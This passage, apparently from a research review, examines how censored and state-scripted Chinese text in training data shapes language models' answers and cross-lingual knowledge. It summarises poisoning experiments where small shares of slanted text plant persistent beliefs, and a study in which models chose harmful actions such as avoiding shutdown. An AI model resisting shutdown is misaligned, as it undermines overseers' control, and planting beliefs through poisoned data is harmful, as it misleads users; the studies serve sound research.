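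The state phrases were harder to guess on this measure. Only 6.47% of their beginnings had an entropy of zero, compared with 44% for the general phrases, and their median entropy was 0.836, compared with 0.00241. Many of the general phrases are legal boilerplate, such as the notice that a website reprints an article to spread information and does not endorse its views. The models therefore completed state phrases at least as often as disclaimers that rarely vary.

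This answers the objection quite well, although the researchers counted only exact repetitions of the ten-word beginnings. Their explanation is that state phrases are repeated more often in the training data, but in their sample of CulturaX the typical state beginning occurred 89 times and the typical general beginning 3,469 times. The companies may strip boilerplate from their training data more thoroughly than the makers of CulturaX did. It is also possible that their data contain more official text, but the test cannot settle this, and a completion rate does not measure the share of training data that came from the state.

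A memorised slogan also does not prove that a model has read any particular state article, since companies and universities use the same slogans. The researchers therefore tested longer passages, using 6,499 articles from scripts that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. They took three consecutive sentences at random from each article and gave the models the first half. They counted 50 successful completions, covering 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of the completions, and Claude 3 Sonnet produced only one.

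Some of these are weak evidence. Claude 3 Sonnet's only success was a passage in which a photo caption about Xi's new year message runs into an article that opens with almost the same words, and the model repeated what was in its prompt. Several others are telegrams of condolence, such as those sent after a plane fire in Moscow and the explosion in Beirut. These telegrams follow such a fixed pattern that a model could complete one after learning from others. A 2015 report that the central bank was cutting interest rates is more convincing. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus all continued it in wording close to the original, with the correct size of the cut and both new rates, none of which appeared in the prompt.

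The researchers have since repeated the test of 20-word phrases on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on their project website, models still complete state phrases more often than general web text, and newer and larger models have higher rates. The increase over time is hard to interpret because the procedure changed. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without commenting, and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. They also now accept a match anywhere in the answer, so a longer answer has more chances to succeed. These changes affect state and general phrases alike, so they matter much less when comparing the two within a single model.

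## Experiments that train models on censored or state-written text

Finding official text in a training corpus does not show whether it changes a model's answers. To find out, researchers have to train models on different text and compare the results. The cleanest test would be to pretrain a large commercial model twice, once with state-written articles and once without, but outsiders do not know how companies train their models and could not afford to copy them. Researchers have instead used much simpler models from before the chatbot era, given extra training to models that a company had already pretrained, and built small models from scratch.

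### Word embeddings from two encyclopedias

In 2021 Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings from Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia. Another team had already run a program called Word2Vec on both encyclopedias and on *People's Daily* articles from 1947 to 2016. Each embedding is a list of 300 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a 300-dimensional space. Word2Vec adjusts the arrows until words that appear in similar contexts point in similar directions, so "purse" ends up nearer to "handbag" than to "airplane". If "democracy" appears in different contexts in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, its arrow will point in a different direction.

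To measure the difference, Yang and Roberts drew up lists of political terms in ten categories. The list for democracy had 15 terms, including "multi-party system" and "democratic reform". They then chose 16 words for stability and prosperity and 16 for chaos and decline, because party propaganda portrays China as stable and prosperous and Western democracies as chaotic and declining. They also used a second, more general set of positive and negative words from a Chinese sentiment dictionary. The score of a term t is

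s(t, A, B) = (mean cosine between t and the words in A) − (mean cosine between t and the words in B)

where A is the set of positive words and B the set of negative ones. The cosine is 1 if two arrows point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose A contains only "stability" and "prosperity", and B only "chaos" and "decline". In the Wikipedia embeddings, "democracy" has cosines of 0.30 and 0.20 with the positive words and 0.10 and 0.20 with the negative ones. Its score is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, so it is slightly closer to the positive words. In the Baidu Baike embeddings, the cosines are 0.15 and 0.25 with the positive words and 0.20 and 0.30 with the negative ones, so the score is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05. The Baidu Baike score minus the Wikipedia score is −0.15.

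To calculate the effect size for a category, Yang and Roberts averaged the scores of all its terms in each set of embeddings, subtracted the Wikipedia average from the other, and divided by the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how much they vary). For example, an average difference of −0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.30 would give an effect size of −0.50, the actual figure for democracy. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative number in the table means the category looks worse than it does in Wikipedia.

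| Category | Baidu Baike, propaganda words | Baidu Baike, general words | *People's Daily*, propaganda words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 | −0.29 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.40 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 | −0.81 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Party and state leaders | 0.59 | 1.17 | 1.51 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Baidu Baike mostly differs from Wikipedia in the same direction as the party's newspaper does. Freedom and protest are closer to chaos and decline in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, but hardly any closer to negative words in general, so the difference follows a particular propaganda theme. The figure for the Communist Party is very large, but it comes from a list of only eight terms.

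The last row surprised Yang and Roberts, who had expected negative numbers throughout. The category includes dissidents such as Liu Xiaobo, the Dalai Lama, Hong Kong democrats and disgraced leaders from the Cultural Revolution. Their names are much closer to chaos and decline in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, but also closer to positive words in general. In *People's Daily* they look better than in Wikipedia even on the propaganda words. Yang and Roberts think the likely reason is missing text, since a name that a corpus hardly mentions has no strong relationship with any other word. To check this, they counted the pages that linked to 18 of these people. Wikipedia had more links for two-thirds of them, although Baidu Baike is much larger.

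If they are right, deletion can hide a government's hostility from a test of tone, because a ban on writing about a critic also keeps negative descriptions out of the corpus. But scarcity should produce weak, erratic results, and the two Baidu Baike figures are medium to large and point in opposite directions. The way Baidu Baike's existing entries describe these people may also contribute.

Yang and Roberts next tested whether the differences carried over into a practical tool. They trained programs to classify Chinese news headlines as positive or negative, using about 2,600 headlines on ordinary subjects that people had labelled. The programs represented each headline by the average of its words' embeddings. In each comparison, only the source of the embeddings differed. They tested the programs on about 9,200 Google News headlines that contained the political terms.

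Overall accuracy never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points between the two encyclopedias, but the programs made different errors. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, they tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively, and headlines about party leaders more positively. For example, one program classified a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as negative, while the Wikipedia version and the human labellers called it positive. A developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed this pattern. The effect was weaker in the classifications than in the embeddings. Headlines about the Communist Party showed no consistent difference, even though the party had the largest effect in the embeddings.

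This experiment can't isolate the effect of censorship, as Yang and Roberts acknowledge. Baidu Baike and Wikipedia have different editors, who know and care about different things, and censorship has helped determine who those editors are. Wikipedia is the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike, but the two would still differ if Baidu Baike's deletions were restored.

### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

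Waight and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the text themselves. They took Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. The model was good enough at Chinese to produce sensible answers, but its original training data contained very little Chinese and therefore little or no state-coordinated media.

The researchers prepared three sets of 41,517 documents. The first contained scripted articles. The second contained unscripted articles from the same pool of 46 state-controlled newspapers, both official and commercial. The researchers paired each scripted article with an unscripted one on the same broad topic, from the same year and of similar length, and dropped 6,034 scripted articles that had no match. The third set was a random sample of Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched to the scripted articles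 only on length. It excluded any page with noticeable overlap with scripted news or the Xuexi Qiangguo app.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set for 1,000 steps, using 64 examples of up to 512 tokens in each step. The total of 64,000 examples is larger than the number of documents, presumably because long articles filled several examples or because the training went through some of the text more than once. The researchers saved each model after every 6,400 examples to track how it changed.

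The researchers used low-rank updates to save computing power. A layer in a language model multiplies its input by a large grid of numbers, and ordinary training can change every number in the grid. Low-rank training leaves the grid as it is and learns a correction to add to it, which is the product of two much thinner grids. For a grid of 5,000 by 5,000, ordinary training adjusts 25 million numbers. A correction of rank 32, the main setting, needs two grids of 5,000 by 32, or 320,000 numbers in total. A repeat with rank 8 gave much the same results.

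The researchers then gave every saved version and the original Llama 2 the same short post-training so that they could answer questions. It used 6,706 instructions with model answers, nearly all in English. They then asked each version 144 questions about China, such as whether its courts are corrupt or whether Xi Jinping is a good leader. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer to the same question and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would choose the original model's answer about half the time.

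After further training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of the comparisons on questions in Chinese. Those examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the model's original pretraining data. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also raised favourability, but less than the scripts did. Scripted news also produced the largest increase when GPT-4o rated each answer separately instead of comparing pairs.

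A win rate counts how often one answer is more favourable, not by how much, so the answers themselves are a better guide to the size of the difference. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on web pages both said yes. The model trained on unscripted news said no and described a hybrid system that separates party and government. The model trained on scripts also said no, and added that Chinese socialism is a form of democracy that fully reflects "people's democracy".

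The results were less clear-cut for a question about whether local elections in China are fair. The original model already said that they were, to a certain extent, and the script-trained model praised them without reservation. The model trained on unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers called them fair but listed serious problems, including that candidates need government approval. The model trained on ordinary web pages gave a more favorable answer than that, calling the elections fair and saying that China has a multi-party system.

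The effect was largely specific to China. Answers about Russia, North Korea, Germany, Britain and the United States changed much less, so it is unlikely that the model had simply learned the cheerful tone of official news and applied it to everything.

Training on scripts, which are in Simplified Chinese, also made answers more favourable in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. Waight and colleagues connect this pattern with shared tokens, since Traditional Chinese has the most in common with Simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. Whatever the reason, someone in Taipei who writes in Traditional characters could get answers influenced by newspapers in Beijing. English answers shifted in the same direction as Chinese ones, but less, so comparing the two would understate the total effect.

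The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model, and reached the same conclusions about both the scripts and the other languages. The result therefore holds for more than one model, although Meta made both.

### Other explanations for the shift

The rise after training on ordinary web pages is the main complication. Some of it may still come from the state, because removing pages that overlap with two collections of official text leaves plenty of other official and self-censored writing. Some may come from people who think well of their country and say so unprompted. More training on Chinese text of any kind may also change how a model with very little Chinese answers such questions. The comparison with the original model therefore exaggerates the scripts' effect. The gap between the scripted set and the other two sets is better evidence, because every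 version was trained on a similar amount of Chinese and scored by the same judge.

The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the narrowest and most convincing. Both kinds of article came from state-controlled newspapers in the same years. But the topic categories were broad, such as "local politics" or "business and finance", and the researchers note that paired articles need not have the same theme. If the scripted articles mentioned Xi Jinping and the party's central bodies more often than the unscripted articles paired with them, they would have had more influence on the model's answers about leaders and institutions even without any difference in slant.

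The order of training also matters. In this experiment the state's text came near the end, followed only by a short post-training. Later examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones, because training on new text can overwrite what the model learned before. In an ordinary pretraining run, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of tokens on many subjects. Waight and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, and say they do not know how closely it resembles the training of a commercial model.

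A fourth set, of Chinese text from outside the censors' reach, would have made the results easier to interpret. If training on Taiwanese newspapers or Chinese Wikipedia had also raised favourability towards Beijing, practice in Chinese would be a likely cause, but if it had lowered favourability, the evidence that mainland text was responsible would be much stronger. The researchers also didn't delete anything from a corpus, so they tested propaganda and not censorship. They measured only favourability, mostly by asking for judgements, so the results don't show whether a model trained on scripts would still know, for example, what happened in Beijing in June 1989.

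### How small a share of the text is enough

The extra training used only documents from the set under test, whereas state-coordinated text makes up a small part of any real corpus. Several recent experiments on other subjects have used much smaller shares of slanted text, and they help to show whether a small share could matter.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how training on text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. For some models, they added invented articles, stories and textbook chapters about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the text. They then had each model choose between a well-behaved action and a harmful but useful one, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained without the added documents chose the harmful action 45% of the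 time. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%.

The favourable documents also had a large effect on questions for which the researchers had written no documents (a fall from 40% to 6%), while the unfavourable ones had no effect on those questions. One possible reason is that the web already contains many stories about dangerous AI, so more of them added little. If so, the effect of 1% of a corpus depends on what the rest contains. Flattering text about a government might then have the most influence where critical text is scarce, as it is under censorship.

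*Social Priors* (2026) also found an effect at 1%, this time by further training an existing model. The documents described AI users as either well-meaning or ill-intentioned, and the model's stated beliefs about its users moved in the same direction. This happened even when documents about ill-intentioned users made up only 1% of the training tokens. In other tests, the beliefs of models trained on opposite descriptions still differed after the models received a message saying that their training had included false information.

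Smaller shares have had effects too. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found that models pretrained on data containing 0.1% slanted text kept the resulting preferences and false beliefs after post-training. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which false medical claims made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The usual measure of quality also did not reveal the slant in Yang and Roberts's headline programs.

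These shares are in the same range as the rough estimate of about 0.08% for state-coordinated text in a multilingual corpus, but the figures are only loosely comparable. The experimenters wrote documents closely related to the questions they would later ask. Tice and colleagues, for instance, averaged about 2,800 documents per question they trained on. By contrast, most of the matched pages in CulturaX share only some passages with a state article.

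The share of wrong text among text about a particular subject may matter more than its share of the whole corpus. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of four Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on text about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France. Some of the text stated each fact correctly and the rest gave a plausible wrong answer. When 10% of the text was wrong, the models gave the wrong answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it was over 55%.

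The true statements offered a lot of protection while they were in the majority. If the same holds for state-written text, the relevant figures from CulturaX are the much higher match rates for documents that mention particular leaders and institutions, rather than the overall rate. But Churina and colleagues' results are not a sound basis for predicting the size of the effect. Their models could already answer the questions correctly, and the capital of France is a different kind of question from whether Mao Zedong did more good than harm.

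Two of their other findings affect what an auditor should look for. As the share of false text rose, the proportion of unclear answers stayed roughly constant, typically between 25% and 35%. The models mostly replaced true answers with false ones rather than becoming more hesitant, so an audit that looked for hedging would have missed the change. The false answers also carried over to other languages only imperfectly, much as the scripts had less effect on English answers than on Chinese ones.

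Labelling the source of a text may do little to stop a model from believing it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents and found that the models' beliefs changed even when the documents carried clear signs that they were false. The signs weakened the effect only for the most outrageous claims. A state news agency's masthead is a much milder signal than a notice that the article is untrue, so the masthead alone probably would not make a model discount the content.

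### Whether post-training undoes the effect

After Waight and colleagues briefly post-trained their models in English, the slant from scripted news largely remained in answers to Chinese questions. They then had GPT-4o translate the same instructions into Chinese and repeated the experiment. The effect shrank for all three sets of documents. This matters because commercial developers also post-train their models in Chinese, with far more than the 6,706 examples used here.

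The smaller effect could have two explanations. Training on Chinese questions and answers may have overwritten some of what the model learned from the news. But the baseline, the original Llama 2, also went through the Chinese post-training. If that made its answers more favourable to China, the gap would shrink even if the other models were no less slanted than before.

Tice and colleagues gave their models more realistic post-training, using more than two million example conversations and then pairs of better and worse answers. The favourable documents still helped afterwards. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on additional stories about bad AI behaved worse than the ordinary model before post-training but slightly better afterwards. The researchers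 suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct, although they report that other ways of adding such text had a lasting bad effect.

They also found that adding the favourable documents only in the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit. This supports the concern that Waight and colleagues' design gave the state's articles extra weight by putting them last. The timing of Chinese text in a commercial training run could therefore matter too, but companies rarely publish it.

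Post-training may also fail to remove a slant because it covers other subjects. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, the post-training safety examples mainly covered misuse and offensive content rather than the scheming and power-seeking that the researchers tested. They think this mismatch explains why the best-behaved model became slightly worse in several settings.

Post-training that addresses politics may change what a model writes more than what it has learned. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared a model before and after such training. The researchers identified patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to partisan positions, then artificially strengthened them. Before post-training, strengthening a pattern made the model write like an advocate for the corresponding side. Afterwards, it produced balanced text, such as a remark that there are various perspectives on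 abortion, although the partisan patterns were still there. If the same happened with a slant towards Beijing, users would see hedging where the pretrained model would have praised Beijing. An audit that measured only favourability would record an improvement, even if the answers still left out relevant facts.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the method of post-training also affects how easily a learned slant can be reversed. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to favour one side to varying degrees, then tried to bring them back to neutral. A second round of supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers, succeeded whenever the new examples were roughly balanced between the two sides.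 Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much less effective. Balanced data barely shifted the models, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to return to neutral.

Liu and colleagues created these preferences in post-training, so a slant acquired during pretraining might be easier or harder to remove. Their corrections also used reworded versions of the test questions. To correct a model's answers about China this way, a developer would have to know which questions to include. A balanced set of answers would also be hard to define when one side of the argument is missing from the Chinese text.

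A slant can also pass from one model to another. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models, some from other companies, on the output of their partisan models. The smaller models took on the same preferences, even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so a model could acquire a political slant even if its developer never collected any of the text that first caused it.

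## Whether facts missing in one language are supplied by another

Chinese censors cannot delete anything from English-language newspapers, and commercial models train mostly on English. A fact removed from Chinese text may therefore still be in a model's training data. Chinese speakers will be unable to get that fact from the model only if it cannot use what it learned from English when answering in Chinese.

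Suppose workers at a factory go on strike, and censors delete every Chinese post about it within a day. An American newspaper reports the strike and names its leader as Li Wei, and a few other English-language sites repeat the story. Later, someone asks a chatbot in Chinese who led the strike. The model has to connect the factory's name in Chinese characters with its English spelling, retrieve a fact it learned from an English sentence, and express it in Chinese. If it succeeds, the user learns the leader's name despite the deletion, though it may be written in the wrong characters, because several Chinese names are spelled "Li Wei" in English and the newspaper did not print the characters. If it fails, the user may get a wrong name or a vague answer, while someone who asks in English gets the right name.

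Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 facts like this one. The model gives 60 of them in English and 30 in Chinese, and it would have given 45 in Chinese if censors had not deleted the posts. Censorship has therefore removed 15 facts from the model's Chinese answers. The gap between the two languages is 30, but half of it would exist anyway, because the model is weaker in Chinese or because fewer people wrote about the subject in Chinese. Most research on cross-lingual transfer measures this gap, but to measure the loss from deletion, researchers have to change the training text.

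### Removing a subject from the whole corpus

The closest thing to a controlled test of deletion comes from research on biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full text and others on a version without material related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter, much like a Chinese platform's blocklist, dropped any document that contained at least two listed terms. This removed about one document in twelve, presumably including a lot of harmless science.

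The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the subject when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. Further training on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text did not easily restore the missing knowledge, but the models could still use a fact when the prompt included a passage that stated it. A chatbot that searches the web could therefore fill such a gap if its search finds uncensored pages.

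O'Brien and colleagues also found that tests of missing knowledge are easy to design badly. On the original version of their multiple-choice benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A test of censored facts would need the same precaution, since a model can often guess which of four statements about a government sounds like propaganda.

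The researchers also tried adding false text. They had a language model rewrite biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This was no better than filtering alone at keeping facts out of the model, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false papers familiarised the models with the concepts and so helped them guess.

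This filter covered the entire corpus, so the models could not learn the subject from other text. Chinese censorship removes text in only one language and often replaces it with an official account. The experiment is therefore best read as the extreme case of deletion.

### Removing facts from one language

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, came closer to the Chinese case by deleting facts from Persian text while leaving them in English. They took a small, 572-million-parameter model trained only on English and computer code, and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text. Like Chinese, Persian shares neither a script nor much vocabulary with English.

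The researchers tested 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. For each fact, the model rated Persian sentences that contained the right answer or one of four plausible wrong ones. Random guessing would score 20%. The original model, which had never trained on Persian, scored 26.0%, which the researchers treated as the floor. They then trained separate models on different versions of the Persian text.

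| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% |
| Random sentences removed, all relevant ones kept | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| Sentences naming both the subject and the answer removed | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced with neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| No Persian training | – | 26.0% |

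Removing random sentences made no difference, so the losses came from the missing facts rather than the smaller amount of text. The model trained with every Persian mention of the subjects removed scored 6.4 points above the floor, compared with 20.6 for the model trained on the complete text. English text alone therefore gave less than a third of the benefit that English and Persian text gave together.

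Partial deletion did much less damage. When Oji and colleagues removed only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer, the model probably pieced many facts together from neighbouring sentences. A censor who deletes only the plainest statements of a fact may likewise leave enough hints for a model to learn it. However, Chinese social media censors usually delete whole posts, which leaves less surrounding text to learn from.

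The model did worst when neutral sentences replaced the deleted ones. Oji and colleagues suggest that the bland sentences may have weakened what the model had learned from English, or that repeating a few templates may have harmed training in general. If the first explanation is right, a Chinese page that names a dissident but contains nothing important about them could be worse for a model than no page. Real official writing is more varied than these templates, so the result may not apply to it.

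How often a subject appeared in English made a large difference to whether the model could answer in Persian. General subjects, such as Einstein, had a median of 196,000 mentions in the English text, while those from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284. After the deletions, the model gave the right Persian answer for 41.5% of the general facts that it had answered correctly in English. For Persian-related facts the figure was 25.0%, no better than for the model that had never trained on Persian. Even for subjects with one to ten million English mentions, the figure was only 51%, against 82% for the model trained on complete Persian text.

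*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a larger model, OLMo-7B, through training and reached a similar conclusion. How well the model recalled a fact depended mainly on how often it appeared, in any language. English text did supply some facts that were rare in other languages, especially those involving names.

These results suggest that a model's knowledge of the Tiananmen crackdown, which foreign writers have covered for decades, should survive deletions from Chinese text much better than its knowledge of a strike in a provincial town. But the model in the Persian experiment was tiny by current standards and learned all its English first. Commercial models are far larger and are usually trained on a mix of languages throughout pretraining, so they may transfer more between languages.

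### Why knowledge stays in one language

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) provided an influential early measure of consistency between languages, which compares how a model ranks the possible answers to the same question in two languages. According to Waight and colleagues, research of this kind found that consistency depends heavily on how much vocabulary the two languages share. But consistency does not prove transfer, since a model may have learned the same fact separately in each language.

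To rule that out, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They pretrained models from scratch on two languages in equal amounts and inserted documents stating each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted an equation for accuracy in language A:

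accuracy = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

N_A and N_B are the numbers of documents that stated the fact in languages A and B. β_A is the average gain in accuracy in A from one more document in A, and β_B is the gain in accuracy in A from one more document in B. The ratio β_B / β_A is the value of a document in B relative to one in A. If one more Arabic document raised accuracy in Arabic by 0.05 points and one more English document raised it by 0.01, an English document would be worth 20% of an Arabic one. The straight line is an approximation, because accuracy rises quickly at first and then more slowly.

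In a model of 360 million parameters trained on English and Arabic, a foreign document was worth 0.9% of a native one, averaged over both directions. At that rate, about 110 English documents would be needed to match one Arabic document. For English and Russian, the figure was 1.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters did better, at 5.9%, but still needed about 17 foreign documents to match each native one.

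Gaber and colleagues then trained models on English and an exact copy of English that used different token numbers. The two "languages" had the same grammar, words and content, so the model only had to learn which tokens matched. Transfer between them was practically zero, even at 7 billion parameters. The researchers next forced each pair of matching tokens to share part of their internal representation. A document in one copy was worth 8.6% of a document in the other when the pairs shared 20% of their representation, and 82.7% when they shared 50%.

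Separate tokens are therefore enough to keep knowledge from passing between languages, although other differences between languages may add to the problem. This makes Traditional Chinese a more promising source of missing facts than English, because it shares many characters with Simplified Chinese. The favourable tone that Llama 2 learned from scripted news carried over to Traditional characters, and facts from Taiwanese newspapers might carry over to Simplified characters in the same way.

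Another explanation is that a model may store what it learns from different languages in different weights. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that some of a model's weights matter mainly for particular groups of languages. If training on an English report changes mostly weights that serve English and similar languages, the model will make little use of those weights when answering a question in Chinese. This fits the experiments with separate tokens, since separate tokens may be one reason that weights specialize by language.

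Research on English as an internal pivot suggests that facts should transfer more easily from English. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues examined whether models trained mainly on English process other languages through English. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) summarises later researchers' argument that models convert a question in another language into something like English, find the answer and convert it back. Errors can occur in either conversion. A model that works this way could answer a Chinese question from English reports, so deletions from Chinese text would matter less. Gaber and colleagues gave both languages equal weight, so their models were probably less likely to develop a pivot than a commercial model trained mostly on English.

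### Transfer in commercial models

Commercial models transfer a good deal of knowledge between languages. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, including Mandarin Chinese, and translated each question into the other 11. One question asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, which is well known in Germany but hardly discussed elsewhere.

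The best model overall, Gemini 2.0 Pro, was right in both the original language and the test language in 41.6% of cases. The other cases include facts it didn't know in the original language as well as facts it failed to transfer. Of the facts it gave correctly in the original language, it transferred 65.0%. GPT-4o transferred 67.0%, and small open-weight models transferred between 17% and 40%. In the Qwen 2.5 series, the share transferred levelled off at around 14 billion parameters, although larger models knew more facts.

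A shared script helped too. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts easily among languages written in the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the European ones. It transferred only 23.5% of facts from Portuguese to Japanese, but did comparatively well between Chinese and Japanese.

Newer models do better. Piratla and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right in both languages in about 51% of cases. But the test covers obscure facts, and a fact is usually missing from one language's Wikipedia because its editors weren't interested in it. Knowledge of heavily reported events that censors have removed from mainland sites should transfer more easily. The test also counts a fact on Chinese Wikipedia as available in Chinese, even if every mainland site omits it.

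Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *INCLUDE-2.0*, using over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, each with an English translation. They separated questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those in mathematics, from questions about particular places, and divided the local questions by whether English reference works cover the answer or it is found mainly in local sources. GPT-5.5, asked in the original language, correctly answered 86.1% of the local questions covered by English reference works and 72.5% of those that depended on local sources.

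On local facts, all four commercial models did better in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 percentage points. Most open-weight models did better in English. Faulty translations may partly explain the commercial models' lower English scores, since GPT-5.5 produced the English versions and people did not check them all. Still, the result suggests that a model's English answers may not show everything it has learned.

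The case most relevant to censorship is a fact that a model gives in English but not in the local language. Romanou and colleagues compared how often this happened with local facts and with universal ones such as mathematics. The rate was at most 5.8 percentage points higher for local facts, so most of these failures seem to come from general difficulty with the language. The models as a group failed about 14% of the local questions in both languages. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of these failures, which suggests that neglect can leave large gaps even without censorship.

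Neither figure measures Chinese censorship, because many of the questions come from school exams and official licensing tests, and mainland exams are unlikely to cover banned events. A model could answer every Chinese question correctly and still lack the facts that censors removed.

### Facts that a model has learned but does not give

To find out why models fail on such questions, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints. Its success rate was 34.5% with the question alone, 41.4% when the prompt named the language in which the fact was well known, and 47.4% when it also gave the title of the original article. The rate rose to 94.3% when the prompt contained the relevant passage in the original language. The model could therefore read across languages almost perfectly, and its main difficulty was retrieving the fact.

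In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) recovered facts from models without giving them outside information. They told the models to consider where a fact came from, choose a language to reason in, and answer in the language of the question. On the ECLeKTic questions, this raised accuracy by 15 percentage points over a direct answer, compared with 6 points for reasoning in the language of the question and 9 for reasoning in English. The models therefore already held many of the facts, and English was not always the best language for retrieving them.

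The same method added 16 points on more general facts that Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested, so models can fail to retrieve a fact even when it was available in the language of the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (2026) describes a related problem within a single language, where a model recognises the correct answer among several options but can't produce it without them. Multiple-choice tests may therefore overstate how many facts a model would give a user.

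Piratla and colleagues argue that when large models learn a fact in one language, they mostly still have it in other languages but are less certain of it. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti was established, a question drawn from a Hindi article. In Hindi, the model reliably gave the right year, 1992. In other languages its answers varied widely, but their average was close to the Hindi answer. If the model couldn't retrieve the fact at all in those languages, there would be no reason to expect its guesses to centre on the right year.

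The researchers then asked each ECLeKTic question ten times in each language and averaged numerical representations of the answers' meaning. For about 90% of the questions, the averages in the original language and the other languages were about as close as two correct answers would be. This measure is imprecise, since two sentences that differ only in a name can have similar representations. Names also seem to cause much of the drop in accuracy when questions are translated. When the researchers left the names in a translated question in their original script, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70% of the lost accuracy.

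This is hard to reconcile with the nearly complete separation that Gaber and colleagues found. Their models were much smaller and had no post-training, and each invented fact appeared in a limited number of training documents. A large commercial model may have been trained on translations, dictionaries and bilingual pages where the same names appear side by side. It seems reasonable to expect severe gaps for facts that appear in only a handful of English articles, and unstable answers for better-known ones.

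Censorship may also cause errors that Piratla and colleagues' questions could not reveal. Their questions concern subjects on which the other languages have little or no text, so the training data doesn't favour any particular wrong answer. But Chinese text may contain thousands of copies of the official version of a censored event. The model could then give the same wrong answer in Chinese even if asked ten times.

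### Territorial disputes

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2024) asked models about disputed territories in the languages of the countries that claim them, and found that a model's answer could change with the language. A model might, for instance, say the Spratly Islands belong to China when asked in Chinese and to Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese.

Such a model may have learned both claims and repeated the one that is more common in the language of the question, so its answer doesn't show that it failed to learn the other. This can happen without censorship, because newspapers in free countries also tend to support their own country's claims. Claims of ownership also have no agreed answer to score against. For example, Romanou and colleagues' benchmark can count as correct whatever answer is accepted locally on disputed events and political questions.

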